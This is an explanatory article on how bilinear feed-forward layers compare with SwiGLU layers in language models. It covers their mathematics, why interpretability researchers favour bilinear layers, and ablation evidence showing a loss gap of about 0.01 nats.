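# How closely bilinear layers match SwiGLU layers in language-model loss and learned features

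## What bilinear and SwiGLU layers compute

A bilinear layer computes two linear projections of its input and multiplies them element by element. A SwiGLU layer does the same, except that one projection first passes through a smooth curve called the Swish function. Most current language models contain SwiGLU layers, while bilinear layers are rare outside research. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, are interested in bilinear layers because they can read the layer's exact computation from its weights, without running the model on data. Whether this helps anyone who studies ordinary language models depends on how much accuracy a model loses without Swish, and on whether the features researchers read from bilinear weights resemble those that SwiGLU models learn.

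### The feed-forward layer and its gated versions

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Attention layers pass information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, process each token's vector separately, and the transformer adds their output to the input vector. MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023).

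The original feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first, W, maps the input x to a longer vector, whose entries are called hidden units. An activation function then acts on each hidden unit. ReLU, a common choice, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The second matrix, P, maps the result back to the original length. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, describes these steps as a memory lookup, an interpretation that goes back to Geva and colleagues. In this view, each row of W is a key that the input matches to some degree, and the layer adds the corresponding column of P to its output in proportion to the match.

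A gated linear unit (GLU) adds a third matrix, V. Each hidden unit multiplies two projections of the input, a gate from W and a value from V. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2017) introduced the GLU in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, with a sigmoid on the gate, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Shazeer (2020) applied the design to the transformer in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* and tried other functions on the gate, including Swish.

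| Layer | Output for input x, without biases |
|---|---|
| ReLU | P · max(0, Wx) |
| GLU (original) | P · (σ(Wx) ⊙ Vx) |
| SwiGLU | P · (Swish(Wx) ⊙ Vx) |
| Bilinear | P · (Wx ⊙ Vx) |

Here ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and Swish(z), also called SiLU, means z · σ(z). Notation and terms vary between papers. Some put the activation function on V, and some leave out P and call the product alone a "bilinear layer". The bilinear layer is older than SwiGLU. Dauphin and colleagues compared it with their own GLU and credited it to Mnih and Hinton, who published it in 2007.

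The model families that adopted SwiGLU include PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen (Ge, Yang and Nie, *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). The Nemotron-3 architecture, on which *Training nGPT* (2026) builds, is an exception because it has no gate and squares the output of a ReLU.

### Equal size and equal compute

With the same number of hidden units, a GLU has 50% more feed-forward parameters than the two-matrix layer, so it might predict text better only because it is larger. Shazeer removed that advantage by cutting the hidden width by a third. His models follow T5-base, an encoder-decoder transformer (one part reads the input text, the other writes the output) with vectors of length 768. The ReLU layer has 3072 hidden units and 2 × 768 × 3072 weights, about 4.72 million. The gated layers have 2048 hidden units and the same number of weights, 3 × 768 × 2048. Each weight is used in one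 multiplication per token, so the amount of arithmetic is also the same. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) applies the same rule to a decoder-only model, which predicts text from left to right. Its hidden width is 8/3 of the vector length, compared with 4 times the vector length in the ungated model.

Layers that do equal amounts of arithmetic can run at different speeds. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), the SwiGLU model at first ran slower, mainly because its reduced width of 5,456 divides badly among a GPU's processing units. *Training nGPT* reports that SwiGLU is up to 5% slower than squared ReLU at the same parameter and operation counts. "Matched compute" therefore means equal parameters and equal arithmetic, but not necessarily equal training time.

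Bilinear and SwiGLU layers both have three matrices of the same shapes, so comparing them requires no correction for width. The only extra computation in SwiGLU is one evaluation of Swish per hidden unit.

### One hidden unit, with the input and its reverse

Suppose a hidden unit has a gate of 2 and a value of 3 for some input x. In the bilinear layer, its output is 2 × 3 = 6. In the SwiGLU layer, the gate first becomes 2 × σ(2) = 2 × 0.881 = 1.76, so the output is about 5.28.

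Replacing x with −x changes the sign of both projections, so the gate is −2 and the value is −3. The bilinear unit gives 6 again, because the two minus signs cancel. The SwiGLU unit gives −2 × σ(−2) × −3, which is about 0.72 because σ(−2) is only about 0.119.

The two SwiGLU outputs add up to 6, the bilinear output, and they do so for any gate and value. Write g for the gate and u for the value. The SwiGLU unit computes g · σ(g) · u, which is the bilinear output gu multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Reversing the input leaves gu as it was and turns σ(g) into σ(−g). The sigmoid satisfies σ(g) + σ(−g) = 1, so the two outputs sum to gu. The matrix P only forms weighted sums of the hidden units, and the result carries over to the whole layer:

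SwiGLU(x) + SwiGLU(−x) = Bilinear(x)

Both sides have the same W, V and P, and neither has biases.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) gives an equivalent form, writing Swish(z) as the sum of z/2 and (z/2) · tanh(z/2). Multiplying the first term by the value gives half the bilinear output, which is the same for x and −x. Multiplying the second by the value gives a term that changes sign when x does. In the example, these products are 3 and 2.28, so the SwiGLU output is 5.28 for x and 0.72 for −x. Every bias-free SwiGLU layer is therefore half a bilinear layer plus a part that depends on the sign of the input. GELU, another smooth activation function, has the same symmetry, so GELU-gated layers split in the same way.

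A bilinear layer lacks the second part, so it gives the same output for x and −x. Suppose a model marked plural nouns with a positive amount of some direction and singular nouns with a negative amount. A bilinear layer could not use that direction alone to respond to plurals and ignore singulars. It could still respond to the product of that direction with another one, which changes sign when only one of the two reverses. The transformer also preserves the sign outside the layer by adding the layer's output to its input. The next layer therefore receives x + Bilinear(x) in one case and −x + Bilinear(x) in the other, and those vectors are in general neither equal nor opposite.

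A SwiGLU unit multiplies the output of its bilinear counterpart by σ(g), where g is the gate value, so how closely the two match depends on the gate. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is near 1 and the two agree closely. When g is near zero, SwiGLU gives about half the bilinear output, and when g is large and negative, it gives almost nothing. Ge and colleagues measured gate values in small trained models. In a SwiGLU model with 30 million parameters, only 5% of gate values exceeded 0.88, where σ(g) is about 0.71, but these accounted for 55% of the summed squares of the gate-value products. By this measure, more than half of the signal came from the region where SwiGLU is closest to a bilinear layer. The model was far smaller than working language models.

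### Swish with an adjustable β

*Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) named Swish and defined it as Swish(z) = z · σ(βz), where σ is the sigmoid and β is a parameter. SiLU is the case β = 1. As β grows, σ(βz) approaches a step function that is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, so Swish approaches ReLU. At β = 0, the sigmoid equals ½ for every input, so Swish is the linear function z/2.

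A SwiGLU layer with β = 0 therefore gives half the output of a bilinear layer with the same weights, and doubling P removes the difference. Raising β from zero toward infinity changes the layer from a bilinear one (up to the factor of two) to a ReLU-gated one. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) turn a trained SwiGLU model into a bilinear one by lowering β to zero during fine-tuning.

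The following outputs are for the same hidden unit as before, with gate 2 and value 3 at input x.

| Gate function | Input x | Input −x | Input 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Swish, β = 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Swish, β = 1 | 5.28 | 0.72 | 23.57 |
| ReLU (limit of large β) | 6 | 0 | 24 |

With any Swish gate, the outputs for x and −x add up to 6, since σ(βg) + σ(−βg) = 1 for every β. β controls how unevenly the layer divides that total between x and −x. When Ramachandran and colleagues trained an image classifier with learnable β, the learned values spread between 0 and 1.5, with a peak near 1. That network had no GLU layers, so the result is at most a hint of the values a language model would learn.

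The last column of the table shows what happens when the input doubles. The gate and the value both double, so a bilinear layer's output grows by a factor of four. The output of a bias-free ReLU layer only doubles. Of the activation functions in the JAX software library, only ReLU, leaky ReLU and the identity have this doubling property, according to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). SwiGLU's output does not grow by a fixed factor. In the example, it rises about 4.5-fold when x doubles but falls from 0.72 to 0.43 when the reversed input doubles.

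In *PowLU*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attribute extreme activation values in SwiGLU models to nearly quadratic growth at large positive inputs. They link those values to instability in low-precision training, where number formats cover a narrower range. A bilinear unit grows quadratically whether its gate is positive or negative, so this concern should apply to it at least as much. Jiang and colleagues compared SwiGLU with two gates that grow more slowly, but not with a bilinear layer.

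### What biases add

Everything above assumes layers without biases, the constants that a layer can add to its projections. With a bias b on the gate and c on the value, one bilinear unit computes

(g + b)(u + c) = gu + (cg + bu) + bc

With biases b and c, a bilinear layer's output has three terms, which Pearce and colleagues call interaction, linear and constant. The linear term changes sign with the input, so the layer can distinguish x from −x. With b = c = 1, the unit with gate 2 and value 3 outputs 3 × 4 = 12 for x and (−1) × (−2) = 2 for −x. Doubling x also no longer quadruples the output, because the three terms grow at different rates. In a SwiGLU layer with biases, SwiGLU(x) + SwiGLU(−x) no longer equals the bilinear layer's output, because negating x no longer negates the gate and the value.

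A bilinear layer with biases can be rewritten as one without biases by appending a constant 1 to every input vector, which turns the biases into an extra column in W and in V. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) handles biases in feed-forward layers the same way. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) also relies on the underlying algebra, a one-to-one correspondence between general polynomials in d variables and polynomials in d + 1 variables whose terms all have the same degree. Methods that analyze a bias-free layer from its weights can therefore also analyze a layer with biases.

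Trained models do not always make good use of the extra terms. Pearce and colleagues observed that models often learned quadratic patterns where a learned constant would have worked better. Biases did help greatly in one artificial task, where a network had to compare a similarity score with a threshold. They left biases out of most of their experiments and saw no harm to performance. Shazeer's transformer layers also have no biases, and neither do the Qwen, Llama and Gemma feed-forward blocks that Shi and Fu examined, so the bias-free case applies to many current models.

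### The interaction matrix of one unit

Let w be the row of W that produces a unit's gate, and v the row of V that produces its value. The bilinear unit computes (w·x)(v·x), which expands to the sum of w_i v_j x_i x_j over all pairs of input coordinates i, j. The coefficients w_i v_j form a square matrix that describes the unit completely.

A case with two input coordinates shows the whole construction. Let w = (1, 1) and v = (2, 1). The input x = (1, 1) then gives the gate 2 and value 3 used earlier, and for a general input the unit computes

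(x₁ + x₂)(2x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + x₂²

The products w_i v_j split the coefficient 3 into 1 for the pair (1, 2) and 2 for the pair (2, 1). That split has no effect on the output, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number. Pearce and colleagues accordingly keep only the symmetric part of the matrix, which puts 1.5 in each place:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 1 |

This is the unit's interaction matrix. The matrix for a direction in the layer's output is the sum of all hidden units' matrices, each weighted by how strongly P writes that unit along the direction. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) builds its task-specific matrices with the same kind of weighted sum and treats them as symmetric for the same reason. Sharkey stacks all the units' matrices into a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array that fully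 describes what the bilinear layer computes. Symmetry also lets researchers decompose an interaction matrix into perpendicular input directions, each with a positive or negative weight.

A SwiGLU unit has no fixed matrix of this kind. Its output is the bilinear output times σ(w·x), so the weight on every pair of coordinates changes with the input. w and v still determine the output for any given x, but the units do not add up to a single matrix that holds for all inputs.

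### Loss and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.2 would have a loss of −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 5, as if the model had to guess among five equally likely tokens. Shazeer reports the loss under the name log-perplexity, while Dauphin and colleagues report perplexity.

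A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of perplexities. If one model's loss is 0.01 nats higher than another's, its perplexity is about 1% higher (e^0.01 ≈ 1.01), whether the losses are near 1 or near 4.

Some papers report gaps as a percentage of the loss, which is not the same as a percentage of the perplexity. Ge and colleagues found that a gate which fades to zero for large inputs ended with a loss 0.122% above SwiGLU's in their models with 30 million parameters. From a loss of 3.554, that is 0.0043 nats, or about 0.43% in perplexity. Differences in perplexity points also need conversion, because the same difference is a larger gap in nats when perplexity is lower. In the convolutional models of Dauphin and colleagues, bilinear layers reached a perplexity of 61 and sigmoid-gated GLUs were about 20 points lower, a gap of roughly 0.4 nats per word. At a perplexity of 200, the same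 20 points would be about 0.1 nats.

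## The case for dropping the gate's nonlinearity and the case for keeping it

Researchers who want to drop Swish accept a slightly higher loss for a layer they can analyze exactly. Most developers of large language models keep a nonlinear gate or some other activation function. They mostly don't argue for this choice explicitly, and recent comparisons of feed-forward layers often omit the bilinear layer.

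### Extending the mathematics of attention-only transformers

Sharkey starts from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021), which analyzed small transformers that had attention layers but no MLPs. Once the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier token) is known, such a model is a chain of matrix multiplications. Elhage et al. expanded this chain into a sum of paths from input to prediction and studied each path separately. They left out MLPs because activation functions prevent this expansion, since the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs.

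A bilinear layer multiplies two projections of its input, so when the input is a sum, the product can be expanded into separate terms. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP's input is the token's initial vector plus the output of every attention head. Sharkey expanded the product into terms that combine the initial vector with itself, the initial vector with a head, or one head with another. With 12 heads, each projection has 13 inputs, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 terms, each a product of known weight matrices and attention patterns. The attention patterns still depend on the input through a softmax, and Sharkey's expression has no normalization layers. He wrote it out for one layer and left deeper models to the reader.

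Sharkey's second argument is about how a layer builds new features from old ones. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents something. He describes any MLP as a linear map whose outputs are then multiplied by a "modifier". In a ReLU layer, the modifier is 1 or 0 for each hidden unit, and in general you can find it only by running the layer. In a bilinear layer, the modifier is the gate, which is a linear function of the input, so every output is a sum of contributions from pairs of input features.

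In a bilinear layer without biases, features interact only in pairs, so the outputs for single features and pairs determine the output for any number of features. With three features, the combined output is the sum of the pair outputs minus the sum of the single outputs. For example, suppose a bilinear unit's gate and value both equal the sum of three features' contributions, which are 1, 1 and −1. The single outputs are 1, 1 and 1, and the pair outputs are 4, 0 and 0, so the rule correctly gives 4 − 3 = 1. The rule fails for a ReLU unit that receives the same contributions. Its single outputs are 1, 1 and 0, and its pair outputs are 2, 0 and 0, so the rule gives 2 − 2 = 0, but the unit actually outputs 1.

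Sharkey hoped that this would help researchers understand networks with too many features to list. Neural networks may represent far more features than they have hidden units, perhaps exponentially many. Instead of listing them all, researchers might understand a smaller set of basic features and the rules by which a layer combines them. He described this part of the note as speculative and left testing it to later experiments.

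The third-order tensor that exactly describes a bilinear layer can still be too large to understand. For vectors of length 768, it has 768³, or about 453 million, entries, although the layer has only 4.7 million weights at the width Shazeer used. Sharkey expected that researchers would need to focus on the largest entries or decompose the tensor into a few dominant parts.

### A "drop-in replacement"

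Pearce, Sharkey and colleagues called bilinear layers an "interpretable drop-in replacement" for current activation functions. A bilinear layer can take the place of a SwiGLU layer, and they judged that the swap reduces performance only minimally.

Pearce and colleagues contrasted this approach with the usual ways of studying MLPs. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions, identify features but do not explain how the weights produce them. Other methods replace the MLP with a trained approximation or estimate its effects from gradients, but both depend on example inputs and may fail on inputs unlike them. A bilinear layer's interaction matrices apply to every input. Pearce and colleagues also suggested that researchers could prove limits on a layer's output by measuring how much of the weights an explanation leaves out.

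In practice, their method for language models still needed data, because it starts from a chosen output direction, and in deeper models they took these directions from sparse autoencoders. The claim that the approach is viable "even for large language models" rests on fairly small models, the largest of which had 335 million parameters.

Bilinear layers are a "drop-in" replacement only before training, as one of Pearce and colleagues' experiments shows. A public challenge had asked researchers to work out the hidden rule by which a trained image classifier labelled its inputs. The weight-based method did not work on the original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and recovered the rule from its weights. This explains the task and the new network, but does not show that the original network solved the task in the same way.

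### Paying for reliability

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs studies tensor networks, interpretable models built only from additions and multiplications. He replaces softmax attention with a polynomial version and SwiGLU with a bilinear layer. His personal estimate is that the resulting model is somewhere between 15% less efficient and 10% more efficient than the standard one. If it were much less efficient at scale, say by 50%, he doubts that anyone would deploy it at the frontier.

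Even then, Riggs argues, it could have a market. Unreliable models are acceptable for some tasks, such as writing mathematical proofs that a program can check, but errors in self-driving cars can do serious harm. For tasks like driving, developers could train small, specialized tensor networks, or train them to imitate larger models, and customers might pay for reliability that a more capable but opaque model cannot offer. Riggs hopes this would draw investment away from unreliable general-purpose AI.

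The argument depends on whether researchers can reverse-engineer these models, which Riggs calls debatable, though he leans toward yes. In the comments on his post, he ranked interpreting models above further scaling tests. He also expected that training a model to be easy to interpret would further reduce its capability somewhat. When a commenter mentioned earlier work that split ordinary networks into terms of different order, he replied that this approach would fail on tensor networks too, because the number of terms grows too quickly. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so ten layers can multiply up to 1,024 inputs together. Sharkey's method of multiplying everything out is therefore practical only for shallow models, and deeper ones need some form of compression.

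Riggs also values that scaling the input of a bilinear layer scales all of its outputs equally, so each weight's share of the result stays the same. This holds only for the layer itself, because the transformer then adds back the input, which grows at a different rate from the layer's output.

### Gating and early attention

Some evidence suggests that the multiplication in a GLU matters more than the activation function on its gate. An attention head determines which earlier tokens to read by comparing two projections of the token vectors, called queries and keys. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that during training of GPT-style models with 270 million parameters, heads in the upper half of the network became sharply focused on a few tokens while the lower layers feeding them were still changing.

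To test whether this was harmful, Zhu and colleagues cut the learning rate of the queries and keys in the upper layers to a quarter during early training. Final perplexity fell from 26.80 to 26.30 on average over three runs. The same change had almost no effect in a LLaMA-style model. To find out why, they then changed the GPT-style model one component at a time.

| Model | Perplexity gained by slowing early attention |
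|---|---|
| GPT-style, with GELU feed-forward layers | 0.586 |
| The same, with LLaMA's normalization (RMSNorm) | 0.518 |
| The same, without biases | 0.393 |
| The same, with SwiGLU layers | 0.108 |
| The same, with GELU-gated layers (GEGLU) | 0.055 |
| Full LLaMA-style model | 0.018 |

Each row comes from a single pair of training runs. A small gain from correcting premature focusing means that the gated layers had already removed most of it. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the layer's small output early in training. The output is a product of two projections, so it stays small until both respond to the same feature, and few features are stable enough for that at first. After 3% of training, the gated layers in the upper half of the network had outputs less than half as large as those of the GELU layers.

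They concluded that the multiplication was responsible, not the choice of activation function. But they had no bilinear control, and Swish and GELU are very similar curves that both suppress negative gate values, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the multiplication from that of the suppression.

Their theory does allow a prediction for the missing case, the bilinear layer. At the start of training, their formula puts the mean squared output of a SwiGLU layer at 0.216 times that of the GELU layer, and that of a GEGLU layer at 0.256 times. Removing the activation function from the formula gives about 0.71, a much weaker reduction. Most of the difference comes from scale, because Swish roughly halves small gate values and so cuts the squared output to about a quarter. Halving the bilinear layer's initial output matrix P would bring its ratio down to about 0.18, slightly below SwiGLU's.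 If Zhu and colleagues are right about the mechanism, a bilinear layer should bring the same benefit once its initial scale is adjusted, and a fair test would have to make that adjustment.

### What a quadratic layer cannot compute

The main theoretical objection to bilinear layers is that they can compute only polynomials of degree two. A quadratic cannot be zero for all negative inputs and nonzero for positive ones, as ReLU is, because a polynomial that is zero over an interval is zero everywhere. Adding hidden units does not help, since a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic. On inputs between −1 and 1, the quadratic closest to ReLU is z²/2 + z/2 + 1/16, with a maximum error of 1/16. The maximum error of the best quadratic grows in proportion to the range, reaching 0.625 for inputs between −10 and 10.

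SwiGLU does not have this restriction. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), a theoretical study of how transformers learn from examples in their input, uses a model that needs both ReLU units and products, and notes that SwiGLU can supply either one, depending on β. Fixing β at 1 does not reduce this range, because scaling the gate weights has the same effect as changing β, apart from an overall factor that P can absorb. A SwiGLU layer with very small gate weights and a large P can therefore approximate any bilinear layer of the same width arbitrarily closely on any bounded set of inputs. Bilinear layers cannot approximate every SwiGLU layer in this way, so dropping Swish only reduces what the layer can represent.

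A cutoff can also help models that store more features than they have dimensions. Such features overlap, so each one slightly activates the others. Sharkey notes that an activation function can remove small amounts of this interference. A bilinear unit shrinks small signals, since 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01, but does not eliminate them. A SwiGLU unit does not eliminate them either, because when its gate input is close to zero, its output is about half the bilinear unit's.

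Pearce and colleagues accept that a bias-free bilinear layer models only pairs of features, but they found that this was a problem only in artificial tasks. With biases, a bilinear unit can compute both AND, as xy, and OR, as 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), for inputs that are 0 or 1. The limit also applies to each layer separately, and a deep network has many layers, along with softmax attention and normalization. The theory doesn't establish how much worse a trained language model performs when its feed-forward layers are quadratic, so the loss has to be measured.

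The exact shape of the gate seems to matter little in small models. Ge and colleagues tested a fading gate that was slightly worse than SwiGLU at 30 million parameters but had a slightly lower loss at 9 million in all three pairs of runs. Their gate was still nonlinear, so the result does not extend to removing the activation function entirely.

### The cost of a small gap

A loss difference that looks negligible can be expensive for a developer who spends heavily on training. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg at NVIDIA compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. At the largest size, SwiGLU's training loss was about 1% lower, or 0.015 nats. They estimate that this is equivalent to a 20–25% speedup of pretraining, or 15–20% after allowing for SwiGLU's slower running speed.

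The estimate follows from how slowly loss falls with compute. In the reference curve, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.054, so lowering the loss by 1% takes about 1.20 times as much compute (1.01^(1/0.054)). At a loss of 1.5, a gap of only 0.01 nats would correspond to about 13% more compute.

SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU in training loss also widened from 0.4% at 1 billion parameters to 1% at 30 billion, which is a reason not to trust comparisons made only on small models. The comparison didn't include bilinear layers. Squared ReLU has no separate value projection, and the models used an unusual training method that keeps weight vectors at a fixed length. The example shows the consequences of a gap of a given size, but not how large the bilinear gap is.

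### What developers use

SwiGLU is still the common choice in recent open models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 models use squared ReLU, although *Training nGPT* recommends SwiGLU for its normalized version of that architecture. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) proposes a GLU with fewer weights and tests it with GELU, ReLU and SiLU, which it lists as widely used activation functions. The list does not include the identity function, which would make the layer bilinear.

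Squared ReLU is similar to a bilinear layer. When w·x is positive, each unit computes (w·x)², as a bilinear unit with identical gate and value weights would. Otherwise it outputs zero. *ParGLU* (2026) also observes that SwiGLU is approximately a product of two projections for small inputs. Both of the layers that developers prefer therefore contain a quadratic part and suppress it for negative gate inputs. Their preference is evidence for keeping the suppression, but not for avoiding multiplication.

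It is also unsettled whether squared ReLU or SwiGLU gives a lower loss. *Training nGPT* found a lower loss with SwiGLU, but *ParGLU* found the opposite in a model with 75 million parameters. *ParGLU* found a lower loss still when a layer contained units of both kinds. Each configuration had one training run.

This record is only indirect evidence against bilinear layers. A developer may use SwiGLU because bilinear layers did worse in unpublished tests, or because SwiGLU has worked before and existing software runs it well. *Training nGPT*, *ParGLU*'s ablation and Zhu and colleagues all leave the bilinear layer out of their comparisons, so those comparisons provide no evidence against it.

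Some interpretability researchers avoid the choice by approximating the existing model instead of changing it. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* derives formulas for the quadratic function that best fits a given MLP or GLU, and reports that the fits explain over 95% of the variance in network outputs at the end of training. This gives researchers something like an interaction matrix without retraining, but the matrix describes only the approximation, and the few percent of variance it misses could still matter to the model's predictions.

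### Points in dispute

Sharkey described bilinear layers as "very slightly below state of the art", and Pearce and colleagues also call the difference in loss marginal. A frontier developer could agree that the gap is small and still consider a tenth more compute too much to make up for it. That much extra compute may be reasonable for someone building a small model for a task where failure is dangerous.

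The two sides can also disagree about what to hold equal in a fair comparison. Pearce and colleagues found a small gap when both models saw the same data and almost none when both trained for the same time, and concluded that bilinear layers have little disadvantage if data is abundant. They note that a faster implementation of the gated layers could change the equal-time result. Riggs counted batches of data and assumed that all his models ran equally fast per step, because softmax attention had an optimized GPU program and his replacement did not. A commenter preferred to count arithmetic operations, which do not depend on hardware, and added that speed in use may matter more to customers than training speed.

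It is also unclear whether the gap changes with scale. Sharkey wrote in 2023 that he knew of no test of bilinear layers at larger sizes. Riggs's tensor models compared better at about 500 million parameters than at the size of GPT-2 small, but he suspects the training settings he borrowed favoured standard attention at the smaller size.

If conversion took little compute, developers' preferences would matter less, because researchers could remove the nonlinearity from a released SwiGLU model themselves. Pearce and colleagues tried this on one model with one fine-tuning schedule, and they expect longer training to shrink the remaining gap. However, conversion may change the weights in ways that matter for explaining the original model.

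How much this matters for existing systems depends on whether findings about bilinear models also hold for SwiGLU models. Riggs's plan does not depend on this, since he would deploy the bilinear model itself. But researchers who want to explain models already in use need the findings to carry over. A bilinear model with equally low loss would help them little if it used different features to make its predictions.

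## The loss gap in two encoder-decoder ablations

Many later claims that bilinear layers lose little accuracy go back to one table by Shazeer. Sharkey cites his paper when describing bilinear layers as better than standard MLPs, and Pearce and colleagues cite it as evidence from "large models" that bilinear layers lag only marginally behind SwiGLU. Shazeer's models had about 220 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A year after his paper, a larger team that included him repeated the comparison. Both studies are ablations, which change one component of a model and keep everything else the same.

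### Shazeer's eight feed-forward layers

Shazeer trained eight versions of T5-base at matched compute, differing only in the feed-forward layer. The training task, span filling, comes from the paper that introduced T5, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019). It removes 15% of the tokens from a passage and puts a marker in each gap. The encoder reads the remaining text, and the decoder writes the missing pieces. For example, if "Lisbon leaves" is removed from "the train to Lisbon leaves at nine", the decoder has to supply those two words.

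The passages came from C4, a large collection of web text. Each training step used 128 examples, each with 512 input tokens and 114 output tokens, and full training took 524,288 steps, or about 34 billion input tokens. Shazeer measured the loss on text held out from training. He also trained four models of each type for an eighth as long, and the numbers in brackets show how much the loss varied between those runs.

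| Layer | Loss after 65,536 steps, four runs | Loss after 524,288 steps, one run |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| Swish, ungated | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| ReGLU (ReLU gate) | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |
| GEGLU (GELU gate) | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |

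After full training, the bilinear model's loss was 0.012 nats above SwiGLU's and 0.029 nats below the ReLU model's. Most of the improvement from ReLU to SwiGLU therefore came with the multiplication. Adding a sigmoid to the bilinear layer's gate raised the loss by 0.015 nats, and adding ReLU instead lowered it by only 0.003 nats.

Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated layers and credited "divine benevolence". *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) argues that the multiplication gives a GLU squared terms, so its error falls faster than an ungated layer's as parameters are added. In small regression problems, the error of GLUs did fall faster, except on a dataset of California house prices. The theory fits the large improvement from ReLU to bilinear in Shazeer's table. But a GLU with an activation function can fit different quadratics in different parts of the input range, while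 a single bilinear layer has only one quadratic for the whole range. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the two to improve equally fast.

### The repeat with two kinds of position information

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer, including the bilinear layer, which they call LiGLU. Their baseline was an encoder-decoder model with ReLU layers and 223 million parameters. They used the same span-filling task and number of steps as Shazeer.

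They ran the comparison with two ways of representing word order. The main experiments used relative attention, which adjusts attention scores according to the distance between tokens. An appendix reports the same experiments with learned position embeddings, where the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector. Both sets of results include the bilinear layer.

| Final loss | ReLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU | Bilinear minus SwiGLU | Gap as share of loss | Gap in perplexity |
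|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | 1.677 | 1.648 | 1.636 | 0.012 | 0.73% | 1.2% |
| Fedus and colleagues, relative attention | 1.838 | 1.798 | 1.789 | 0.009 | 0.50% | 0.9% |
| Fedus and colleagues, learned positions | 1.865 | 1.816 | 1.806 | 0.010 | 0.55% | 1.0% |

Losses are not directly comparable between the two studies, since even the ReLU baselines differ by 0.16 nats. Within each study, though, the gap between the bilinear and SwiGLU models is about 0.01 nats, and this holds in all three comparisons. The bilinear model also ran 1.7% more steps per second than SwiGLU with relative attention and 1.6% more with learned positions.

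GELU and Swish were the only gate functions that beat the bilinear layer in every comparison. Sigmoid gates were always worse than bilinear, by 0.015 to 0.018 nats. ReLU gates were slightly better than bilinear in Shazeer's models but worse in both of the later ones, by 0.005 and 0.016 nats.

### The share of SwiGLU's gain that remains

Another way to judge the gap is to ask how much of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU a bilinear layer keeps. The share is the bilinear layer's improvement divided by SwiGLU's:

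(ReLU loss − bilinear loss) / (ReLU loss − SwiGLU loss)

In Shazeer's models, bilinear layers achieve about 71% of SwiGLU's loss reduction over ReLU (0.029/0.041). In Fedus and colleagues' models, they achieve 82% with relative attention (0.040/0.049) and 83% with learned positions (0.049/0.059). Using GELU as the baseline instead of ReLU changes these figures by about one percentage point.

The difference between 71% and 82% means little, because the share is a ratio of small differences between single runs. If Shazeer's bilinear loss had been 0.005 nats lower or higher, the share would have been 83% or 59%, respectively. These results don't support an estimate much more precise than "roughly three quarters".

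The share also depends on how much SwiGLU gains over an ungated layer, which varies between setups. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found SwiGLU 1.17 times as efficient as GELU in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, after trying three learning rates for each version. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reported similar performance from SwiGLU and GELU with training settings taken from GPT-3, but Falcon's developers suspected that SwiGLU might need its own settings. If SwiGLU gains almost nothing, the gap in nats is still informative but the share is not.

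### Is the gap larger than the noise?

The shorter runs give the clearest evidence that the gap is real, because each average covers several models. In Shazeer's early results, the gap is 0.016 nats. If his bracketed figures are standard deviations, that is about 2.9 times the standard error, the typical chance variation in a difference between two averages. Fedus and colleagues trained five models of each type. With relative attention, their early losses were 2.127 for SwiGLU and 2.149 for bilinear, a gap of 8.4 standard errors. With learned positions, the losses were 2.168 and 2.180, a gap of 4.2 standard errors. Chance is unlikely to explain all three gaps.

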